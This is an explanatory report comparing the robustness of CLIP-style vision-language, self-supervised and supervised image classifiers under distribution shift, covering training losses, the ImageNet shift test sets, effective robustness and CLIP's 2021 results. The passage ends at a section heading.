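# How vision-language, self-supervised and supervised image models hold up under distribution shift

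## Three ways to train an image model, and what a distribution shift is

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one name from a list of classes. Its developers train it on one collection of images and usually measure its accuracy on other images from the same collection. The pictures people later give it are often different. They may come from other cameras or countries, or be drawings when the training images were photographs. Researchers call a systematic difference between training and test images a distribution shift, and they call a model robust if its accuracy drops little under such a shift.

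A classifier trained on photographs of dogs can use fur, colour and the lawn behind the animal, but a pencil sketch shows little of these. *SketchTransfer* (2019) points out that the shape of the ears is often the only clear difference between sketches of dogs and cats. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) reports results for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, on PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each time, the network was trained on three of the four kinds of picture and tested on the fourth. It classified 87.7% of the photographs correctly, but only 54% of the sketches. Accuracy falls more steeply for a network trained only on ImageNet, the standard set of about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via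 Random Convolutions* (2020) reports accuracies of 12.04% and 10.28% for two AlexNets on sketches of those same classes, though picking one class out of 1,000 is also a harder task.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to convolutional networks relying more on texture and background than on overall shape. People tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so blue water is a good sign of a sea turtle in most photos but doesn't help identify one on a beach. The water is a spurious feature, meaning it is correlated with the class in the training data but isn't part of what defines the class.

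AlexNet learned from class labels. Developers now also train image models on images alone, or on images paired with text from the web. This report covers how well each of these three kinds of model keeps its accuracy under distribution shift, and whether any advantage comes from the text, the training images or the way the models are tested.

### What each kind of training compares

All three kinds of training produce an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector, or embedding). They differ in the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

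A supervised model compares its prediction with a label that a person assigned. The network gives each class a score $s_k$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 for a picture of a dog, the loss is 0.22. If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Anything in the picture, whether the dog's ears or the lawn, lowers the loss if it raises the probability of the correct label.

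Self-supervised models do without labels. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, makes two distorted copies ("views") of every image in a batch by random cropping, colour changes and blurring. For a view $i$ and its partner $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau}}$$

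where $z$ is the vector for a view, sim is cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, at most 1) and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count. The loss is small when the two views of one image lie close together and the views of all other images in the batch lie further off. The choice of distortions turns out to matter a good deal. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, and a network can pair them up by colour alone, so Chen and colleagues distort the colours as well. Training without labels thus still contains a human decision, namely which changes to an image ought to leave its vector alone.

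DINO also compares views of one image, but does not contrast them with other images. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) use two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives large crops, the student receives large and small ones, and both output a probability distribution over dimensions with no assigned meaning. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions, $-\sum_k P_t^{(k)}(x) \log P_s^{(k)}(x')$, for different crops $x$ and $x'$. Only the student learns directly from this loss; the teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. The two networks could match each other by giving the same output for every image, so Caron and colleagues re-centre and sharpen the teacher's output to prevent this.

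A third self-supervised method, the masked autoencoder, learns by predicting missing pixels. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the encoder receives a random quarter of an image's patches, and a small second network predicts the other 75%. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels, over the hidden patches only. So many patches are hidden because a network can guess a single missing patch from its neighbours without recognising anything.

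Vision-language models compare images with text. The best-known is CLIP, from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, at OpenAI. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both start from random weights. In each step the two encoders process a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ texts, and the training task is to work out which text came with which image. With $x_i$ for the vector of image $i$, $y_i$ for the vector of its text (both scaled to length 1) and $t$ for a learned scale factor, the loss is

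$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the text for image $i$ from all texts in the batch, and the second measures how well it picks the image for text $i$. Each half is ordinary cross-entropy, with the members of the batch as the classes. Radford and colleagues likewise note that each training step resembles a classification task with 32,768 classes (their batch size), one example per class, and a written description in place of each class label. They had first tried predicting the caption word by word, but this took far more computation to reach the same ImageNet accuracy.

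*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduces SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP. SigLIP is trained to classify every image-text pair in the batch separately as matching or not. The loss for one pair therefore does not depend on the similarities of the other pairs, whereas CLIP's loss divides by a sum over the whole batch.

### From an encoder to a classifier

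An encoder outputs vectors, but a classification test needs class names. Researchers get class names from the vectors in three ways, and the same encoder can score very differently depending on which one they use.

Zero-shot classification uses the text encoder and no labelled examples of the task. The tester writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and encodes it. The model predicts the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. The table shows this for one photograph, using made-up similarities and a scale factor of 100, the maximum that Radford and colleagues set for CLIP.

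| Text | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| a photo of a cat | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| a photo of a horse | 0.19 | 19 | 0.03% |

Now suppose a sketch of the same dog has similarities of 0.22, 0.21 and 0.15. All three have dropped, and the probability of "dog" falls to 73%, but the answer is still right. Accuracy depends only on which text has the highest similarity. If the similarity to "cat" had been 0.23, the model would have called the sketch a cat.

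The accuracy of such a classifier depends partly on how the texts are worded. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a" before the class name, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 phrasings. A class name alone can also be ambiguous, because ImageNet has separate classes for the machine and the bird called "crane".

To build a linear probe, the tester freezes the image encoder, computes a vector for each labelled training image of the task, and fits a linear classifier to those vectors. A zero-shot classifier is also linear, but the text encoder computes its weights from the class descriptions. Comparing the two on one encoder therefore changes only where the weights come from, since the image vectors are the same.

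Fine-tuning continues training on the task's labelled images and updates some or all of the encoder's weights along with the new classifier. This usually raises accuracy on the task. Radford and colleagues still preferred linear probes for judging encoders, arguing that fine-tuning can make up for what the original training failed to teach, and so hide those failures.

A masked autoencoder's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether it is tested with a linear probe or fine-tuning. The same encoder reaches 73.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning. When He and colleagues cut the pixel-predicting network from eight layers to one, the linear-probe score fell to 65.5%, but the fine-tuned score barely changed, at 84.8%. The fine-tuned scores alone would therefore hide the difference between the two encoders. Caron and colleagues also found that the results of both methods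 vary widely with details such as the learning rate.

Self-supervised models have no text encoder, so they can't do zero-shot classification until one is added. *LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does this by keeping a finished image encoder locked and training only a text encoder to match its vectors. The method works for both supervised and self-supervised encoders. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) applied it to DINOv2, a successor of DINO, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports 82.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for the next generation. These hybrids complicate the comparison, because the finished classifier has learned from image-text pairs even if its image encoder has not. Jose and colleagues also put two trainable layers on top of the frozen encoder, so in their version the text somewhat influences the image vectors too.

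### Natural and synthetic shift

The dog sketch is one of many possible shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) divides shifts into natural and synthetic. In a natural shift, the test images are unmodified and differ from the training images because someone took or drew them under other conditions. In a synthetic shift, researchers use computation to alter existing images to test robustness.

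For a model trained on photographs, a pencil drawing of a dog is a natural shift, while a photograph of a dog with random noise added to every pixel is a synthetic one. The distinction depends on how the image was made, so a photograph repainted by a style-transfer program counts as synthetic no matter how much it looks like a painting.

Researchers can apply synthetic shifts to any image and set their strength exactly, but a model that withstands them may do no better on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shift often gave little or no robustness to natural shift. They also argued for judging a model by its effective robustness, which is its accuracy under shift beyond what its ImageNet accuracy would predict.

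### What set CLIP apart from an ordinary ImageNet model

Much of the debate about text and robustness began with a comparison between CLIP and models trained on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues set their best CLIP beside a ResNet-101, a standard convolutional network with the same accuracy on ImageNet, and CLIP held up far better on natural shifts. The two models differed in at least these ways:

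| | Original CLIP | Ordinary ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | 400 million | about 1.28 million |
| Source of the images | public web sources, searched with 500,000 queries | ImageNet's own collection for 1,000 classes |
| Supervision | the text found with each image | one human-assigned label per image |
| Loss | contrastive, over image-text pairs | cross-entropy over classes |
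| Architecture | vision transformer plus text encoder | convolutional network |
| Way of classifying | zero-shot, from class descriptions | output layer trained on ImageNet labels |

Equal accuracy on ImageNet removes none of these differences. Any one of them, or several together, could explain the better result, and comparing only the two released models cannot show which. Radford and colleagues cautioned that the large and varied training set, or the use of text, might have produced the robustness whether or not the model classified zero-shot. They also trained versions of CLIP with ResNet image encoders, which makes the architectures more similar, but they modified those ResNets, and the differences in the other five rows of the table remain.

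The problem remains if a self-supervised model replaces the ImageNet model. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP was trained on 400 million images, each used 32 times, and DINO on 1.28 million, each used 300 times. Counting repeats, CLIP processed 12.8 billion images and DINO 384 million, a difference of about 33 times, in addition to the difference in supervision.

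Newer releases are no easier to compare. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 as differing in training images, loss and use of text. SigLIP 2 also combines a text loss with a self-supervised one, so it belongs to two of the three kinds.

A cleaner test requires training new models that differ as little as possible. Liu and colleagues trained a CLIP model and a DINO model from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same image architecture and the same number of passes through the data. The two models still differ in both their loss and their use of text, because DINO's loss cannot use the captions that CLIP's requires.

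## 2019–2020: Test sets and a measure that separate robustness from accuracy

Comparing models trained in different ways requires common test images and a common score. In 2019 and 2020, researchers built six test sets around ImageNet and a robustness score that adjusts for a model's accuracy on ImageNet itself. Later work on CLIP relies heavily on both.

### Six test sets

All six sets share classes with ImageNet, so testers can run an existing ImageNet classifier on them without training it further.

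| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | Images | Classes shared with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | very little; it repeats the original collection | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches instead of photographs | about 50,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, embroidery and other renditions | 30,000 | 200 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 7,500 | 200 |
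| ObjectNet | backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 50,000, of which 18,574 in shared classes | 113 of its 313 |
| ImageNet-C | computed noise, blur, weather and digital damage | the 50,000 validation images, in 15 types of corruption at 5 strengths | 1,000 |

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They sampled it about a decade after the original (*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, 2024), but from Flickr pictures uploaded in the same period as the original images (*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, 2022). Models were still less accurate on the new set. The best models on the old set remained the best on the new one, which is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had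 tuned their models to the old test images over years of reuse. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the models. They are apparently not harder for people, since Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which humans did about equally well on both sets.

Two of the sets replace photographs with renditions, such as sketches and cartoons. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings", so a model trained on ImageNet has seen few renditions. For ImageNet-Sketch, Wang and colleagues gathered sketch-like images to match the ImageNet validation set in classes and size. For ImageNet-R, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), researchers searched Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon" and paid annotators to pick out the pictures that showed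 a lighthouse. They kept to 200 classes, partly because people draw some objects, such as strawberries, more often than others, such as radiators, and partly because annotators would struggle to tell similar classes apart in drawings, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. A supervised ResNet-50 classifies only 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly, according to *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021).

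ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), contains ordinary, unaltered photographs chosen for being difficult. Its makers downloaded labelled images from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites and ran a ResNet-50 on them. They then deleted every image the network classified correctly, along with those it misclassified with low confidence, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes. The remaining images were all ones that this particular network had confidently misclassified, which affects how models score on the dataset.

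For ObjectNet, crowd workers photographed objects while controlling the background, rotation and viewpoint. Accuracy falls by about 40–45% from ImageNet to ObjectNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Some of this drop may not reflect a failure to recognise objects. ImageNet pictures often show a single isolated object, whereas ObjectNet scenes are cluttered, and *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis by Borji, criticises the original test for giving classifiers the whole scene instead of the object alone. Taori and colleagues note that Borji still found a substantial drop after accounting for the problems he had raised.

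ImageNet-C is the only synthetic shift of the six. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying common kinds of damage, such as fog, motion blur and heavy compression, to the ImageNet validation images. They left out alterations designed to fool a particular model. They found that relative corruption robustness, meaning how much accuracy a network loses between clean and corrupted images, hardly changed from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNets.

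### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical models to illustrate the problem with raw accuracy. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

Models with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to do better on the shifted test sets. Across the 78 standard models that Taori and colleagues tested, ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly ($r^2$ = 1.00) and ObjectNet accuracy nearly as well ($r^2$ = 0.95). A new training method may therefore raise ObjectNet accuracy simply because it produces a better classifier in general.

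Subtracting one accuracy from the other doesn't separate robustness from accuracy either. Recht and colleagues found that each point gained on the original test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. The gap therefore narrows as models improve, so a more accurate model looks more robust even if it only follows the same trend as other models.

Effective robustness compares a model with what its ImageNet accuracy would lead one to expect:

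$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}$ is in-distribution accuracy, measured on ImageNet, though researchers later disputed whether ImageNet is the right reference for models trained on other images. The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy under shift of a typical model with that ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues fit it only to standard models, which are trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with no extra data and no technique meant to make them robust. A model on this baseline trend has an effective robustness of zero.

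The trend is close to a straight line once both accuracies have gone through the logit, $\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline as

$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}(w \cdot \mathrm{logit}(x) + b)$$

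where $w$ is the slope, $b$ the intercept, and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. Accuracy can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line through raw percentages can hold only over a limited range. The logit has no such bounds. It also stretches the scale near the ends. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logit, while going from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of errors, adds 0.70. The choice was partly empirical too, as Taori and colleagues found that logits gave the best linear fits.

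For an example with real coefficients, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, report a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49 for the line from ImageNet accuracy to average accuracy on the five natural sets in the table. Take a made-up model with 75% on ImageNet and 50% on the shifted sets:

$$\mathrm{logit}(0.75) = \ln 3 = 1.099$$
$$0.76 \times 1.099 - 1.49 = -0.655$$
$$\beta(0.75) = \mathrm{expit}(-0.655) = 0.342$$

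The line predicts 34.2%, so the model's effective robustness is 50 − 34.2 = 15.8 percentage points. For a model with the same 50% under shift but 85% on ImageNet, the line predicts 45.7%, so its effective robustness is only 4.3 points. Without the logit, a straight line through these two predictions on the raw scale would give a model with 40% on ImageNet an impossible accuracy of about −6% under shift, whereas the logit line gives 14%.

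A model can gain effective robustness and still get worse. Suppose some training technique turns a standard model with 75% on ImageNet and 34.2% under shift into one with 60% and 30%. The line predicts 23.5% for a model at 60%, so effective robustness rises from zero to 6.5 points, although the model now makes more mistakes on both kinds of image. For this reason Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, which compares the changed model $f'$ with the original $f$:

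$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f)$$

In the example it is −4.2 points. Effective robustness measures the distance from the line, and relative robustness measures whether the technique helped on the shifted images. A useful technique needs both to be positive.

### What robustness training and extra data achieved

Taori and colleagues tested standard models, 86 models that used a robustness technique, and 30 models trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. The robustness techniques ranged from adding distortions to the training images to adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to make it fail. They tested the models on seven natural shifts, many synthetic shifts at several strengths, and variants of both.

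The robustness techniques helped little or not at all on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with effective robustness to corruptions ($r$ = 0.24) and almost not at all with effective robustness to adversarial attacks ($r$ = −0.05).

Results on video frames were more mixed. ImageNet-Vid-Robust takes short runs of similar frames and counts a classifier as wrong if it fails on any frame in a run. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so an ordinary ResNet-50 would have been the better choice.

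Robustness training succeeded most clearly on renditions, such as drawings. A ResNeXt-101 trained on images heavily distorted by two methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7, with a relative robustness of 5.7. Neither used extra data. But DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

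Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts. Even there the gains on ImageNetV2 were small:

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images in 11,000 classes | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x32d) | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images from Google's JFT set | 1.1 |
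| ResNet-101 | the same 300 million images | −0.2 |

EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, where the trend predicted a loss of 8.6. On ImageNet-R, models trained on more data gained up to 29.1 points. Taori and colleagues warned that the extra images might include renditions, in which case drawings would not be new to these models. They asked the makers of the Instagram models how common renditions were in their training data.

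The ResNet-101 in the last row shows that a very large training set is not enough. To isolate the effect of dataset size, Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, and on subsets with 500, 250 and 125 of the classes. Accuracy fell with less data, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. They suggested that the variety or quality of the labels might explain why some large datasets help. They also left open the possibility that size could matter beyond ImageNet's scale, which these experiments could not test.

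### The same line in other datasets

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the straight-line relationship holds. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted accuracy under shift against in-distribution accuracy for a range of tasks, scaling both axes with the probit, which is similar to the logit. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that the line accounts for.

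| Trained on | Tested on | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images in 10 classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects, to estimate their pose | the same with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
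| Wildlife photos from camera traps | photos from other camera traps | 66 first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos from camera traps | photos from other camera traps | 63 trained from scratch | 0.536 |

The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. Self-supervised models also fell on the line. They generally learned from the same images as the supervised models, so replacing labels with a self-supervised loss did not by itself produce effective robustness. These results do not show whether the same holds for self-supervised models trained on larger and more varied collections.

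Training-set size behaved as it had for Taori and colleagues. Models trained on anything from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 lay on the same line as those trained on all of it. Miller and colleagues offer an explanation in a simple mathematical model. There are two classes, whose examples form round Gaussian clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. The shift moves the centres to $\pm(a\mu + s\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the spread to $c\sigma$. For a linear classifier with weight vector $\theta$, the two accuracies then satisfy

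$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}) = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{s}{c\,\sigma}\cos(\theta,\Delta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit. The first term is a straight line with slope $a/c$, the same for every classifier. The second is the deviation from it, and it depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one. With the 100,000 dimensions that Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, the cosine is typically about 0.003.

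More training examples from the same source give a better estimate of $\mu$, which raises in-distribution accuracy and, at the fixed slope, accuracy under shift. The new examples contain no information about $\Delta$, so the cosine stays near zero and the model stays on the line. Likewise, another million photographs of dogs can help a classifier recognize photographed dogs, but they contain no information about how people draw dogs. Data from a different source may contain information about $\Delta$ and lift a model off the line, and CLIP, which was trained on web images, does lie above it.

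Under some shifts, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy did not follow a clear line. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on the new hospital. Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. Their mathematical model predicts this rise, because it yields a line only if the shift changes the size of the clouds of data points but not their shape, but they could not fully explain the Camelyon17 results.

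Effective robustness means little for a shift like Camelyon17, since there is no reliable $\beta$ to subtract. Checking whether accuracies follow a line normally requires labelled images from the shifted set. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) avoids the need for these labels by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. Where accuracies follow a line, these rates of agreement follow one with the same slope and intercept.

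### Bent lines, reversed lines and weak models

The trend bends sharply on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance there, which is 0.5% for 200 classes. Above that point, each further percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 on ImageNet-A. The bend arises because the set's makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. That network therefore scores near zero, weaker networks mostly fail on the same images, and accuracy rises quickly among stronger ones. A single line through all the models would make any strong model look robust, whether or not it is. Taori and colleagues therefore fit separate lines on either side of the ResNet-50, and Shi and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out. Crabbé and colleagues include it in their average, which somewhat distorts the coefficients in the worked example.

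The relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift may also curve on the other test sets when accuracy is very high. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) evaluated nearly 1,000 models and found that, in this range, models trained on class labels gain robustness faster than the logit line predicts and come close to vision-language models. A baseline fitted to weaker models would then predict too low an accuracy under shift for the strongest ones.

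In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such cases in several real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. A small simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how spurious features can cause this. Two classes differ in shape, and colour matches the correct class 98% of the time in the training data but the wrong class 98% of the time in the test data. An ordinary classifier relies on colour and reaches about 99% accuracy in training but 14% under shift. A classifier that uses only shape gets about 85% on both, so choosing by in-distribution accuracy would select the classifier that does worse under shift.

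Something similar happens with medical images. In *SpurBreast* (2025), networks learned to classify breast MRI scans from data in which the scanner's magnetic field strength was correlated with the label. They reached nearly 100% accuracy on validation images with the same correlation, but about 50% on test images. In the formula from Miller and colleagues, the cosine is then large and negative, because the shift runs directly against something the classifier relies on instead of in a random direction. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data can also break down for sparse linear classifiers. This can happen if a classifier puts enough weight on irrelevant features, the shift pushes those features against it, and its decisions have small margins.

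Miller and colleagues had suggested that where the linear trend holds, one can pick the best model for shifted data by picking the best one in-distribution. Teney and colleagues object that studies which select models this way will miss any inverse relation between the two accuracies, because they discard the models that would reveal it. The two positions are compatible, since the advice from Miller and colleagues applies only where the trend holds. But the objection means that a linear trend among models selected for high in-distribution accuracy is weak evidence that no model gives up some of that accuracy to do better on shifted data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found such a trade-off in two multimodal language models. Fine-tuning on more examples with spurious features made them more accurate on unseen kinds of spurious features and less accurate on ordinary images.

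Finally, a model can have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate. In the list by Taori and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on blurred images has an effective robustness of 1.3 points on ImageNetV2 but an ImageNet accuracy of 31.9%. EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model they tested at 88.3%, has an effective robustness of 1.1 points. Damaging a model on purpose can even raise its effective robustness, since, as Miller and colleagues point out, a classifier that sometimes guesses at random lies above the line. For example, a model with 85% accuracy on ImageNet and 45.7% under shift is exactly on the line from the worked example. Replacing half its answers with random guesses lowers these accuracies to about 42.5% and 22.9%. The line predicts 15.2% under shift for a model with 42.5% on ImageNet, so the damaged model has gained 7.7 points of effective robustness, while its relative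 robustness is −22.8 points.

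## 2021: CLIP's results under distribution shift, and how they should be scored

In 2021, Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues had used for ImageNet models. These are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB. For the video sets, Radford and colleagues averaged a model's accuracy on single frames with a stricter score that requires a correct answer on every frame in a short run. They did not include synthetic shifts such as ImageNet-C in this comparison.

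### CLIP and a ResNet-101 with equal ImageNet accuracy

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model, a large vision transformer used zero-shot, with a ResNet-101 because both classify 76.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The table gives both models' accuracies on ImageNet and the five photograph and drawing sets.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
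|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

The difference between CLIP and the ResNet-101 is small on ImageNetV2, which closely replicates ImageNet, and large on the other datasets. ImageNet-Sketch gives perhaps the cleanest comparison because it has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet. The ResNet-101's accuracy is 51 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet, while CLIP's is 16 points lower.

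ImageNet-A exaggerates CLIP's lead over ResNet-101. It contains photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and ResNet-101 tends to get them wrong too because it is a deeper network of the same design trained on the same images. The photographs were not chosen for being hard for CLIP. Without ImageNet-A, CLIP's average lead falls from 41.2 points to 32.9, which is still very large.

ImageNet-R is an easier test than ImageNet in one respect, because a model chooses among 200 classes instead of 1,000. CLIP's higher accuracy on ImageNet-R (88.9%, against 76.2% on ImageNet) therefore doesn't mean it recognises drawings better than photographs. To account for such differences, Radford and colleagues compare accuracy on each shifted set with accuracy on the ImageNet classes it shares.

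Their best-known claim is that zero-shot CLIP models shrink the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. That is the largest reduction they found, and other CLIP models closed less of the gap. As a made-up example, suppose a standard model scores 90% on the shared ImageNet classes and 50% under shift, a gap of 40 points. A CLIP model with the same 90% but a 75% smaller gap would score 80% under shift. The 75% figure can't be calculated from the table above, because Radford and colleagues averaged over all seven sets and used the class-matched ImageNet scores.

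### Why testing zero-shot might help

Radford and colleagues had reason to expect this result. A classifier trained on ImageNet can learn patterns that hold only in ImageNet, such as a background that its photographers happened to favour for one class. A zero-shot model has not trained on ImageNet, so it should not be able to exploit those patterns. *CLIP*, the OpenAI blog post that introduced the model, compared ordinary ImageNet models to a student who passes an exam by studying only the questions from past years. CLIP had not studied those questions, so on this view its ImageNet score is a better predictor of how it will do elsewhere.

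Radford and colleagues note in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious features that its own training data share with the test images. Web photographs of sea turtles also tend to show them in the sea, so CLIP could learn to rely on blue water without training on ImageNet. Zero-shot testing therefore rules out only the shortcuts that are specific to the benchmark's own training set.

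A zero-shot model has not been trained on labelled examples from the test's own dataset, but it may have seen the test's classes. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a web picture in a file called "my_golden_retriever.jpg". A model that learns from the picture and its file name has in effect received a labelled example of a golden retriever.

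CLIP also remains weak on kinds of images that its training data hardly cover. OpenAI reports that zero-shot CLIP correctly reads only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard and very easy test, against 99.75% for humans. This fits better with the idea that most of the shifted ImageNet sets were less unfamiliar to CLIP than with the idea that it acquired some general resistance to unfamiliar images.

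Fitting a classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP removed most of the effective robustness. This gives the exam analogy some support, but Radford and colleagues said they could not confidently explain why it happened, and they did not conclude that training on ImageNet causes the gap. They also had few models to compare with, because other groups that had trained on very large collections besides ImageNet usually studied and released their models only after fine-tuning them on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues asked those groups to test their models before fine-tuning as well. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, by Fang, Wortsman and colleagues, later traced CLIP's advantage to the training images rather than the captions.

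### Adapting the class names

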